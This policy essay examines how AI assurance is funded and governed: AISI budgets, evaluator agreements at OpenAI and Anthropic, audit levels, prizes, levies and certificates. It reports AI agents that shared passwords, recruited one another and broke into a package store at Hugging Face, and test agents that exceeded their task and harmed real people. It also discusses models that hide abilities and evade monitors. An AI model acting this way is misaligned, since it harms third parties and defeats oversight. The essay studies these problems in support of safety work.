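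A 100-fold reduction is also less reassuring for a large group of agents than for one. If 700 agents would otherwise have joined an attack and each decided independently, about seven would still join. But agents on the message board shared tools and passwords and recruited one another, so their decisions were not independent, and a single agent could give hundreds of others a way in.

A conventional security audit, which many companies already buy, might have caught another part of the problem. Many of OpenAI's agents shared a login for the package store, and a good auditor would have asked why. The auditor might still have missed the flaws in the store's software, which were unknown at the time. An ordinary audit also would not have examined how the models were trained. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded them for getting around obstacles in ways it never intended.

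### Where the money and people are

British AI assurance has a GVA of £1.01 billion, about 17 times AISI's yearly budget of £60 million, but the two figures are hard to compare. The budget includes computing and other purchases that GVA excludes, and some of the developers' own tests counted in the GVA figure may concern severe risks. AISI also spends part of its budget on risks other than loss of control.

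The British government, however, puts much more direct funding into severe risks than into helping firms develop tests to sell. Its whole £11 million innovation fund for the assurance sector is less than a fifth of what AISI receives in a year. The American centre's yearly budget is smaller than even the British fund.

Grants provide further money. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend, with £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million (£30 million) of technical research on AI safety. These are single programmes spread over different periods, so the amounts can't be added to AISI's yearly budget. They also pay mainly for new methods, and a developer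 would still have to allow their use on its models.

By DSIT's count, Britain has roughly 120 assurance workers for each technical specialist at AISI, but the two groups do some of the same work. Apollo Research, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri include among the firms that grew up around AISI, specialises in studying models that deceive their developers. A count of assurance workers by employer will therefore not show how many study severe risks.

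Some of the most important work barely appears in any of these figures. METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the break-in. METR estimated that the AI it used for the analysis would have cost about $400,000 at list prices, which OpenAI covered. Even at $1,500 a day each, the three investigators' six days on site would have cost $27,000, far less than the computing. Donors can pay for researchers' time, but few non-profits could afford that much computing for every serious incident. So an evaluator that accepts no fee may still need the developer to pay for most of an investigation.

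### The terms of the late-2026 agreements

The developers' new agreements with outside evaluators give better access than most earlier tests did, but the agreements are small. The METR team at Anthropic has company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of the company's own risk teams. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

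OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire as the company's partners. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for those two partners. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for METR and Goodfire.

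| Evaluator at OpenAI | Staff or time | What it examines | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models work against their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | The public, after possible redactions |
| Transluce | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | The public, for released models only; a board committee sees everything |
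| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and the monitors meant to catch it | The public, after possible redactions |
| Goodfire | Researchers working inside OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce, a non-profit, accepts no fee, but OpenAI pays for its computing. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request, though Transluce will publish which requests were refused. Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI's employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. These rights let readers see where an assessment was weak, which a confidential commercial report usually would not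 do.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI gave credible evaluators any access without being forced to, but he thinks the company has fallen short of Altman's promise.

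The rule on internal models is especially limiting. A prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another such prototype, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

A six-week visit can also miss a problem entirely. OpenAI's agents misused the package store on and off for about ten weeks, from early May until late July. A six-week visit starting on a random day of the year would have had only about a 31% chance of overlapping with any of that period. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's four-month pilot comes closer to this, but its 24 person-months are only two years of work for one person, worth about £160,000 at the British assurance sector's average GVA per worker.

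Goodfire is a partial exception to the claim that nobody will pay for work on severe risks. It studies the internal workings of models, which could help researchers detect deception, and Mowshowitz compares its role at OpenAI to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. If the report is right, the work is extremely valuable to a developer, probably because tools that help detect a dangerous model can also help engineers fix an ordinary one. But OpenAI would have bought those tools for its own use, and Goodfire could no longer have assessed OpenAI independently.

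### AISI's guidance on the gaps

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on 12 October, three months after the break-in. AISI says that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their most capable systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. It wants to work with developers on new technical practices and controls, without making them compulsory, and hopes that these will later inform formal standards.

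The guidance exposes a weakness in the arrangement Britain fought to keep in September. A developer that sends AISI every model it plans to release, before releasing it, could still have an accident with a model it never plans to release. AISI would need to see how the company trains its models, uses them internally and responds to alarms. Early access to a finished product provides little of that.

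In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs such tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluations could resume.

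A commercial firm would have struggled to afford that pause. Suppose a firm with 20 specialists, each costing £10,000 a month, had to stop work for six weeks. It would pay £300,000 in salaries with no income from those tests, and might also face claims from the people its agents had harmed. A public institute can absorb such a loss more easily, which is a good reason for the state to do some of this testing itself.

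### Neglect or a division of labour

One reading of this evidence is that the world neglects severe risks because nobody will pay to have them tested. OpenAI's agents misused the same system for about ten weeks, and no outside evaluator was there to question the company's response. When outsiders arrived, OpenAI chose which dates and questions they could investigate. The agreements that followed cover a few dozen people at most.

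The other reading is that institutes, charities and developers cover severe risks while the market tests ordinary products. AISI's budget and METR's work across the industry both support this. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the underlying causes of the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers.

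The two kinds of work also help each other. Transluce makes a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and Apollo Research offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Commercial testers who use such tools may learn to recognise deception in a customer's agent. The companies that sell the tools may be able to fund research that no customer pays for. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a commercial security company, to check its findings about the break-in. If AISI's advice becomes a formal standard, developers may eventually pay for tests that only a few non-profits can perform today.

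The second reading is right that these risks receive attention, but the coverage is thin. Most of the new agreements came after a public accident, and they could end if the developers changed their minds. Narayan made a related point in September when he called testing "good but clearly insufficient" and said he wanted countries to strengthen their defences as well (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

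Britain's promotion of its assurance sector can hardly have caused the failure at OpenAI, an American company testing its own models. Nobody has shown that subsidies for commercial testing drew staff away from METR or AISI. But a larger commercial sector would not have prevented the break-in unless OpenAI had hired testers to examine the prototype, the training and the alarms. Ordinary testing and work on severe risks help each other most when a danger also appears in products that customers use, such as an agent that ignores its permissions. To examine a prototype inside a developer's laboratory, or AI that speeds up the developer's own research, testers would need the developer to give them access, even if the sector were ten times the size.

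## Ways to reduce conflict between safety and sector growth

Assurance firms will work on severe risks if somebody pays them to and developers give them access. Governments can influence both conditions, and they can change who picks the tests and what the firms may claim in a favourable report.

### Separating promotion from priority-setting

A department that has to show growing sales has an incentive to favour tests that sell. A different body could decide which risks most need new tests, while the department continued to promote testing firms. Britain partly separated these roles in July 2026, when AISI and the officials responsible for AI growth came under different departments.

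Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed nearly the opposite in 2024. They wanted AISI, DSIT's AI policy staff and the trade department to form one group that would choose which technologies to support. AISI would supply technical advice, but a trade official could argue for dropping a test for deceptive models if they expected it to sell badly.

Brundage and colleagues want another separate body to check the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron collapsed. The AI version would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw credentials from those who did poor work. Several governments could appoint its board, and many members would come from outside AI and auditing, to make it harder for one government or the industry to capture the body.

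One drawback of separation is that the bodies would compete for staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on testing frontier AI for safety. Another is that if the safety body had no budget, its list of risks could be ignored, however good it was. Officials can also carry old habits into a new agency, as they did after Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission. But two bodies can share experts without sharing the final decision. The business department could comment publicly on the list without having the power to remove a risk from it, and the safety body could control a fixed sum for filling the gaps.

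### Public money for tests without buyers

That sum would do the most good if it paid only for tests that no customer will buy. Britain's innovation fund began with roughly this aim, though most of its money appears to have gone to a measurement centre with commercial goals. A better precedent is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the research funder ARIA. The programme, which had a budget of £59 million when Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wrote about it, pays for research on mathematical guarantees of how AI systems will behave. Few companies would fund such research themselves.

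Governments can build such tests themselves, build them with contractors, give outside organisations grants to build them, or let AI companies build them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* compares these four approaches and proposes nine criteria for choosing between them. It treats conflicts of interest and the need for information and skills as the main difficulties. By that reasoning, a state laboratory should build tests that rely on secret knowledge of weapons, and a university group with a grant could study how AI agents collude.

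Officials may struggle to tell whether a test lacks buyers or its seller simply wants a subsidy. Rich developers would also have an incentive to let taxpayers pay for testing their models. The fund could limit both problems by paying to invent a testing method, then charging developers each time it is used on their models. It should also stop supporting a test once customers appear, as they may for tests of AI agents' permissions.

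### Prizes and milestone payments

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed an initial £50 million for "pull mechanisms", which pay only for results, unlike grants, which fund attempts. These include prizes, milestone payments for completing each stage of a project, and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone develops it. Officials would first study which kind suited each technology.

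One example is a £10 million prize for ways to prove something about a model without revealing confidential details. A developer might prove to an auditor that it had built a model with certain safeguards, or that the training data contained no sensitive information, while keeping the model and the data secret. Companies would then have less reason to refuse a tester to protect confidentiality.

They cite as precedents a NASA contest for lunar landers, in which $2 million of prizes led to $20 million of investment, and a commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Neither closely matches the situation in AI. Judges could watch a rocket take off, hover and land, but experts disagree about what would count as detecting deception in a model. The vaccines were already close to market when donors made their promise, so that scheme is better evidence that guaranteed demand increases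 production of a known product than that it leads to the invention of a new one.

Prizes also favour companies with savings. Suppose each of ten teams must spend £800,000 for a one-in-ten chance of winning £10 million. The expected prize is £1 million, so entering makes sense, but a start-up with £300,000 in the bank can't afford to. The government could instead pay £200,000 to each of ten teams with a convincing prototype, £500,000 to each of the four that do best in a trial, and £6 million to the winner. The total is still £10 million, and the start-up could afford to reach the first payment.

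### One £10 million fund with two payment rules

How a government allocates funding can matter more than the amount. Suppose it has £10 million for new tests. It could pay testing firms 20p for every £1 of new sales, or it could publish a list of severe risks that have no good test and pay for methods that cover them.

| Project | New sales | Sales fund pays | Gap fund pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner for data leaks in chatbots | £22m | £4.4m | £0 |
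| Software for preparing a management certificate | £18m | £3.6m | £0 |
| Test of whether AI agents stop when told to | £9m | £1.8m | £2m |
| Test for agents that help one another evade monitoring | £1m | £0.2m | £4m |
| Test for models that hide an ability from testers | £0 | £0 | £4m |

The sales fund gives 80% of its money to the scanner and the certificate software, and the gap fund gives 80% to the two tests at the bottom. The agent test does reasonably well under both rules, because it covers a severe risk that has begun to worry ordinary customers.

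If GVA is about half of revenue, as it is across the British AI industry, the sales fund could report £25 million of added GVA. The gap fund's projects would add only £5 million. A minister who compared the two figures would probably close the gap fund, even though a bank worried about leaks would have bought a scanner without a subsidy.

Firms could exploit the sales fund. Two friendly companies could each buy £1 million of sham tests from the other and collect £400,000 between them. Others could relabel old contracts as new, or sell many quick tests in place of a few careful ones. The government could prevent some of this by counting only the increase in sales to unconnected customers over the previous year, but the quick tests would still qualify.

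Companies would game the gap fund in subtler ways. A company could lobby to list a risk because it already had a product for that risk, or it could rename an old set of questions. It could also build a test that worked only on the examples the judges were known to use.

Hidden trials would make this harder. Judges could secretly train 20 models to hide an ability, mix them with 20 normal ones, and pay only for a method that identified at least 16 of the altered models while wrongly flagging no more than two normal ones. Someone guessing by coin toss would have less than a one-in-800,000 chance of passing. Planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, so the fund could hold back part of the payment until other testers had used the method successfully on new models.

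### Pooled fees and assigned testers

Even a good method can produce a misleading report if the developer picks a lenient firm to apply it. Under a pooled system, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose and pay the tester. In Gujarat, central payment, random assignment and back-checks together cut false reports by about 80%.

Brundage and colleagues list several possible funding sources, including insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy. They don't yet recommend any because evidence is scarce, but wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. New York and Illinois have shown that a levy is practical. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), both states charge large developers assessments that support the administration of their frontier AI laws, though this is not the same as a fund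 that hires auditors.

A very small levy on developers could fund audits. If their combined revenue were $100 billion, a 0.01% levy would raise $10 million. That would pay for about ten audits, based on Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate of $1 million for an audit lasting months.

Random assignment could send an expert on biased hiring software to test a model's virology capabilities. Developers would also worry about revealing confidential information to an unfamiliar tester. The body running the fund could draw only from qualified testers and let a developer reject one for a stated security reason or conflict of interest. But if only two organisations can do a test, a developer could choose its tester by rejecting the other. Random assignment would therefore work best for ordinary applications, which many firms can test. For frontier models, paying the tester from the fund may matter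 more than assigning the tester at random, though the tester will still need the developer's cooperation.

### Illinois makes developers buy audits

A law can create demand for safety tests that nobody would buy voluntarily. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including a model helping with weapons or escaping its developer's control. Auditors then check whether each company has followed its own framework.

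Illinois's annual audits begin in January 2028. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine could therefore cost a developer no more than a months-long audit, although the bad publicity might cost more.

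The main weakness is that companies write the standards that auditors hold them to. A framework might promise tests before every public release but mention internal prototypes only briefly. A developer could keep that promise, pass its audit, and still have an accident with a prototype, as OpenAI did. Requiring every framework to cover a minimum list of risks would help, and the safety body that sets public funding priorities could maintain the list.

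There may also be too few competent auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 date gives the field about a year and a half to prepare. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on auditing whole AI systems, found that more than 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. A law that requires more audits than competent people can perform will encourage superficial ones. A government could begin with shallow audits of every large developer and require deeper ones as more auditors become available.

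Two California laws signed in September 2026 set criteria for independent organisations that "can assess AI systems and models", according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The laws also create a state register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed for compliance with state law, which should give California's rules more force than a voluntary register would.

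Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they would create separate Californian rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the laws and called for compulsory national requirements. The concern about separate rules is reasonable, but a common standard could take years, and California could accept auditors who meet it once it exists.

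Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways thought compulsory standards would help British testing firms as well as the public, much as emissions limits created business for makers of clean technology. They proposed a three-year timetable and would make standards compulsory only where risks are significant. British ministers have since rejected a testing law for fear of losing access to American models. Illinois has an economy roughly a third the size of Britain's, so it will provide some evidence on whether developers abandon a modest market that requires audits, although an American company may find it harder to leave an American state than Britain.

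### Public contracts and insurance

Governments can also require audits without a general law, by refusing to buy unaudited AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend this especially for health and defence, with contracts that state the depth of the audit, the risks it must cover and the auditor's qualifications.

Hospitals could use a joint contract to share the cost of auditing an AI developer. If 100 hospitals use chatbots that run on the same model, none of them has enough reason to pay £800,000 alone for an audit of the developer. A national health service could demand one audit on behalf of all of them, at £8,000 a hospital, and private hospitals could rely on the same audit. A large public contract is hard to turn down, but the developer might still refuse, and some developers do not sell to governments at all, so procurement cannot replace a law for the most dangerous models.

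Insurers should want honest, strict testing because they lose money if they accept a report that misses a fault. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s for much the same reason. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI from ordinary policies, and to require frontier companies that win public contracts to carry explicit AI cover. The incentive they describe is real, although two of them work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could gain from such rules.

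Insurance creates a much weaker incentive to test for disaster risks. Suppose again that £2 million of tests would cut the yearly chance of a disaster by 1 in 1,000. An insurer whose policy pays at most £10 million would save an average of £10,000 a year. The policy would have to cover £2 billion for one year's savings to repay the cost of the tests. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance is best suited to problems in everyday AI use. For catastrophes, a government could require much larger cover or share the loss itself, and make independent tests a condition of its help.

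### Four levels of assurance

Laws, contracts and insurance policies that call for an "audit" need to specify how thorough it must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, each supporting a stronger conclusion about the developer than the one before.

| Level | Time and access | What an outsider could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through an interface, some internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring danger in this system | Abilities that take more effort to draw out; undisclosed systems |
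| 2. Moderate | Months; deeper access to models, test logs, staff interviews | The company ran the tests it described and followed its own rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas nobody sampled; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to models, records and decisions | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware |
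| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, inspections at short notice | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it wants to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that the first level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more, while the upper two could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought the third might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if investment began soon. Auditors at the third level could not take payment from the company they audited, so pooled fees or a similar arrangement would have to be in place first.

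At OpenAI, a first-level audit of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have covered the internal prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A second-level audit might have found the shared message board if the auditors had happened to sample the right logs. A third-level audit would have covered every model and evaluation from the start. The pilots that OpenAI agreed to in November look most like the second level in their length and access, although each covers only part of the company.

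A hospital board could easily mistake "level 2" for a safety rating, when it only describes how thorough the audit was. A very thorough audit can conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible. Reports should therefore put the audit's conclusion beside its level, and companies should not be allowed to advertise one without the other.

### Certificates that list what nobody examined

Buyers also tend to assume that ordinary certificates cover more than they do. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to name the risks that the auditors left out and explain why. The auditors might have lacked the money or judged a risk irrelevant, or the company might have refused.

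A safety certificate for a hospital chatbot could state that testers had examined version 4.2 for wrong advice about medicines and leaks of patient records. It would also state that nobody had examined whether the underlying model could help make a weapon, and that the supplier had refused testers access to the booking system. When a company withholds records, financial auditors similarly qualify their opinion or decline to give one. The certificate should also lapse after a major change to the chatbot, because a test of version 4.2 may be a poor guide to version 5.

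Long disclaimers are easy to ignore, and a supplier will prefer a certifier that leaves them out. An accreditation body could solve both problems by requiring all certifiers to use the same short list of risks and mark each one "examined", "not examined" or "access refused". The list wouldn't need to describe particular weaknesses, so it would give criminals little help. It would also fit with guidance that national AI institutes have already agreed on, which UK AISI reports asks evaluators to describe each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

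### The roadmap for closing the evaluation gap

A certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and many tests are poor predictors of how models perform in real use. Tiedrich (2026) calls this the evaluation gap in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, noting that models can get inflated scores and that test conditions can differ greatly from those in the real world. The roadmap appeared on the OECD's AI policy site, but it gives Tiedrich's own opinions, not the organisation's.

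Analysis Group's *Affiliate Lee Tiedrich Charts a Path Toward Closing the AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) lists steps that include balancing standardised tests with customised ones, testing applications throughout their lives, and fitting evaluations to the different organisations that build and use AI. For the hospital chatbot, a standard test for data leaks could allow comparison with other products, while pharmacists could write questions about the hospital's own medicines. The hospital would repeat both tests after each major update. The model's developer would need different tests, covering training and internal use.

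Tiedrich expects better evaluation to increase trust and adoption, improve the return on AI investments and give policymakers firmer evidence. This is the most attractive version of the case for the sector, because better evaluation serves both customers and the public. The case is most convincing for risks that both groups want to understand. A government that followed these three steps would still have to decide who funds tests that no customer will pay for.

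### Figures to publish beside GVA

If ministers announce only the sector's gross value added (GVA), officials will work to raise it. A few other figures would show whether the sector was also getting better at finding danger. This example uses two years of invented results.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GVA | £1.4bn | £1.7bn |
| Listed severe risks with a validated test | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
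| Planted faults that testers found | 60% | 45% |
| Serious faults found in real systems | 60 | 90 |
| Serious faults fixed | 48 | 63 |
| Registered tests with public results | 30 of 50 | 45 of 60 |

GVA rose by 21%, but the number of severe risks with a validated test fell, perhaps because new models had learned to recognise one of the tests. Officials could hide such a fall by adding risks that are easy to test for to the list of severe risks, or by splitting one risk into several. Whenever they change the list, they should keep reporting results for the old one as well.

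Testers found 90 serious faults in the second year, up from 60 in the first, but the planted faults suggest that products got worse. If testers find real faults at the same rate as planted ones, there were about 100 real faults in the first year and 200 in the second, and the number left unfixed rose from about 52 to 137. Without the planted faults, nobody could tell whether the increase in faults found came from better testing or worse products.

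The last measure, the share of results made public, requires testers to register each test before it begins. Otherwise a company could publish its three best results and claim complete openness. A result should count as public if readers can see what the testers examined and concluded, even when the method has to stay secret for safety. In the example, the share rose from 60% to 75% while detection got worse.

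Developers may prefer a government to count how many outside evaluators they have let in. They can easily raise that number by allowing short visits and narrow questions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure that such access produces useful results. One way to check is to give two teams the same evidence and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Brundage and colleagues include this among the measures of audit quality that independent watchdogs should publish, and they want reports on the state of the field at least every quarter. The department that promotes the sector should not compile these reports.
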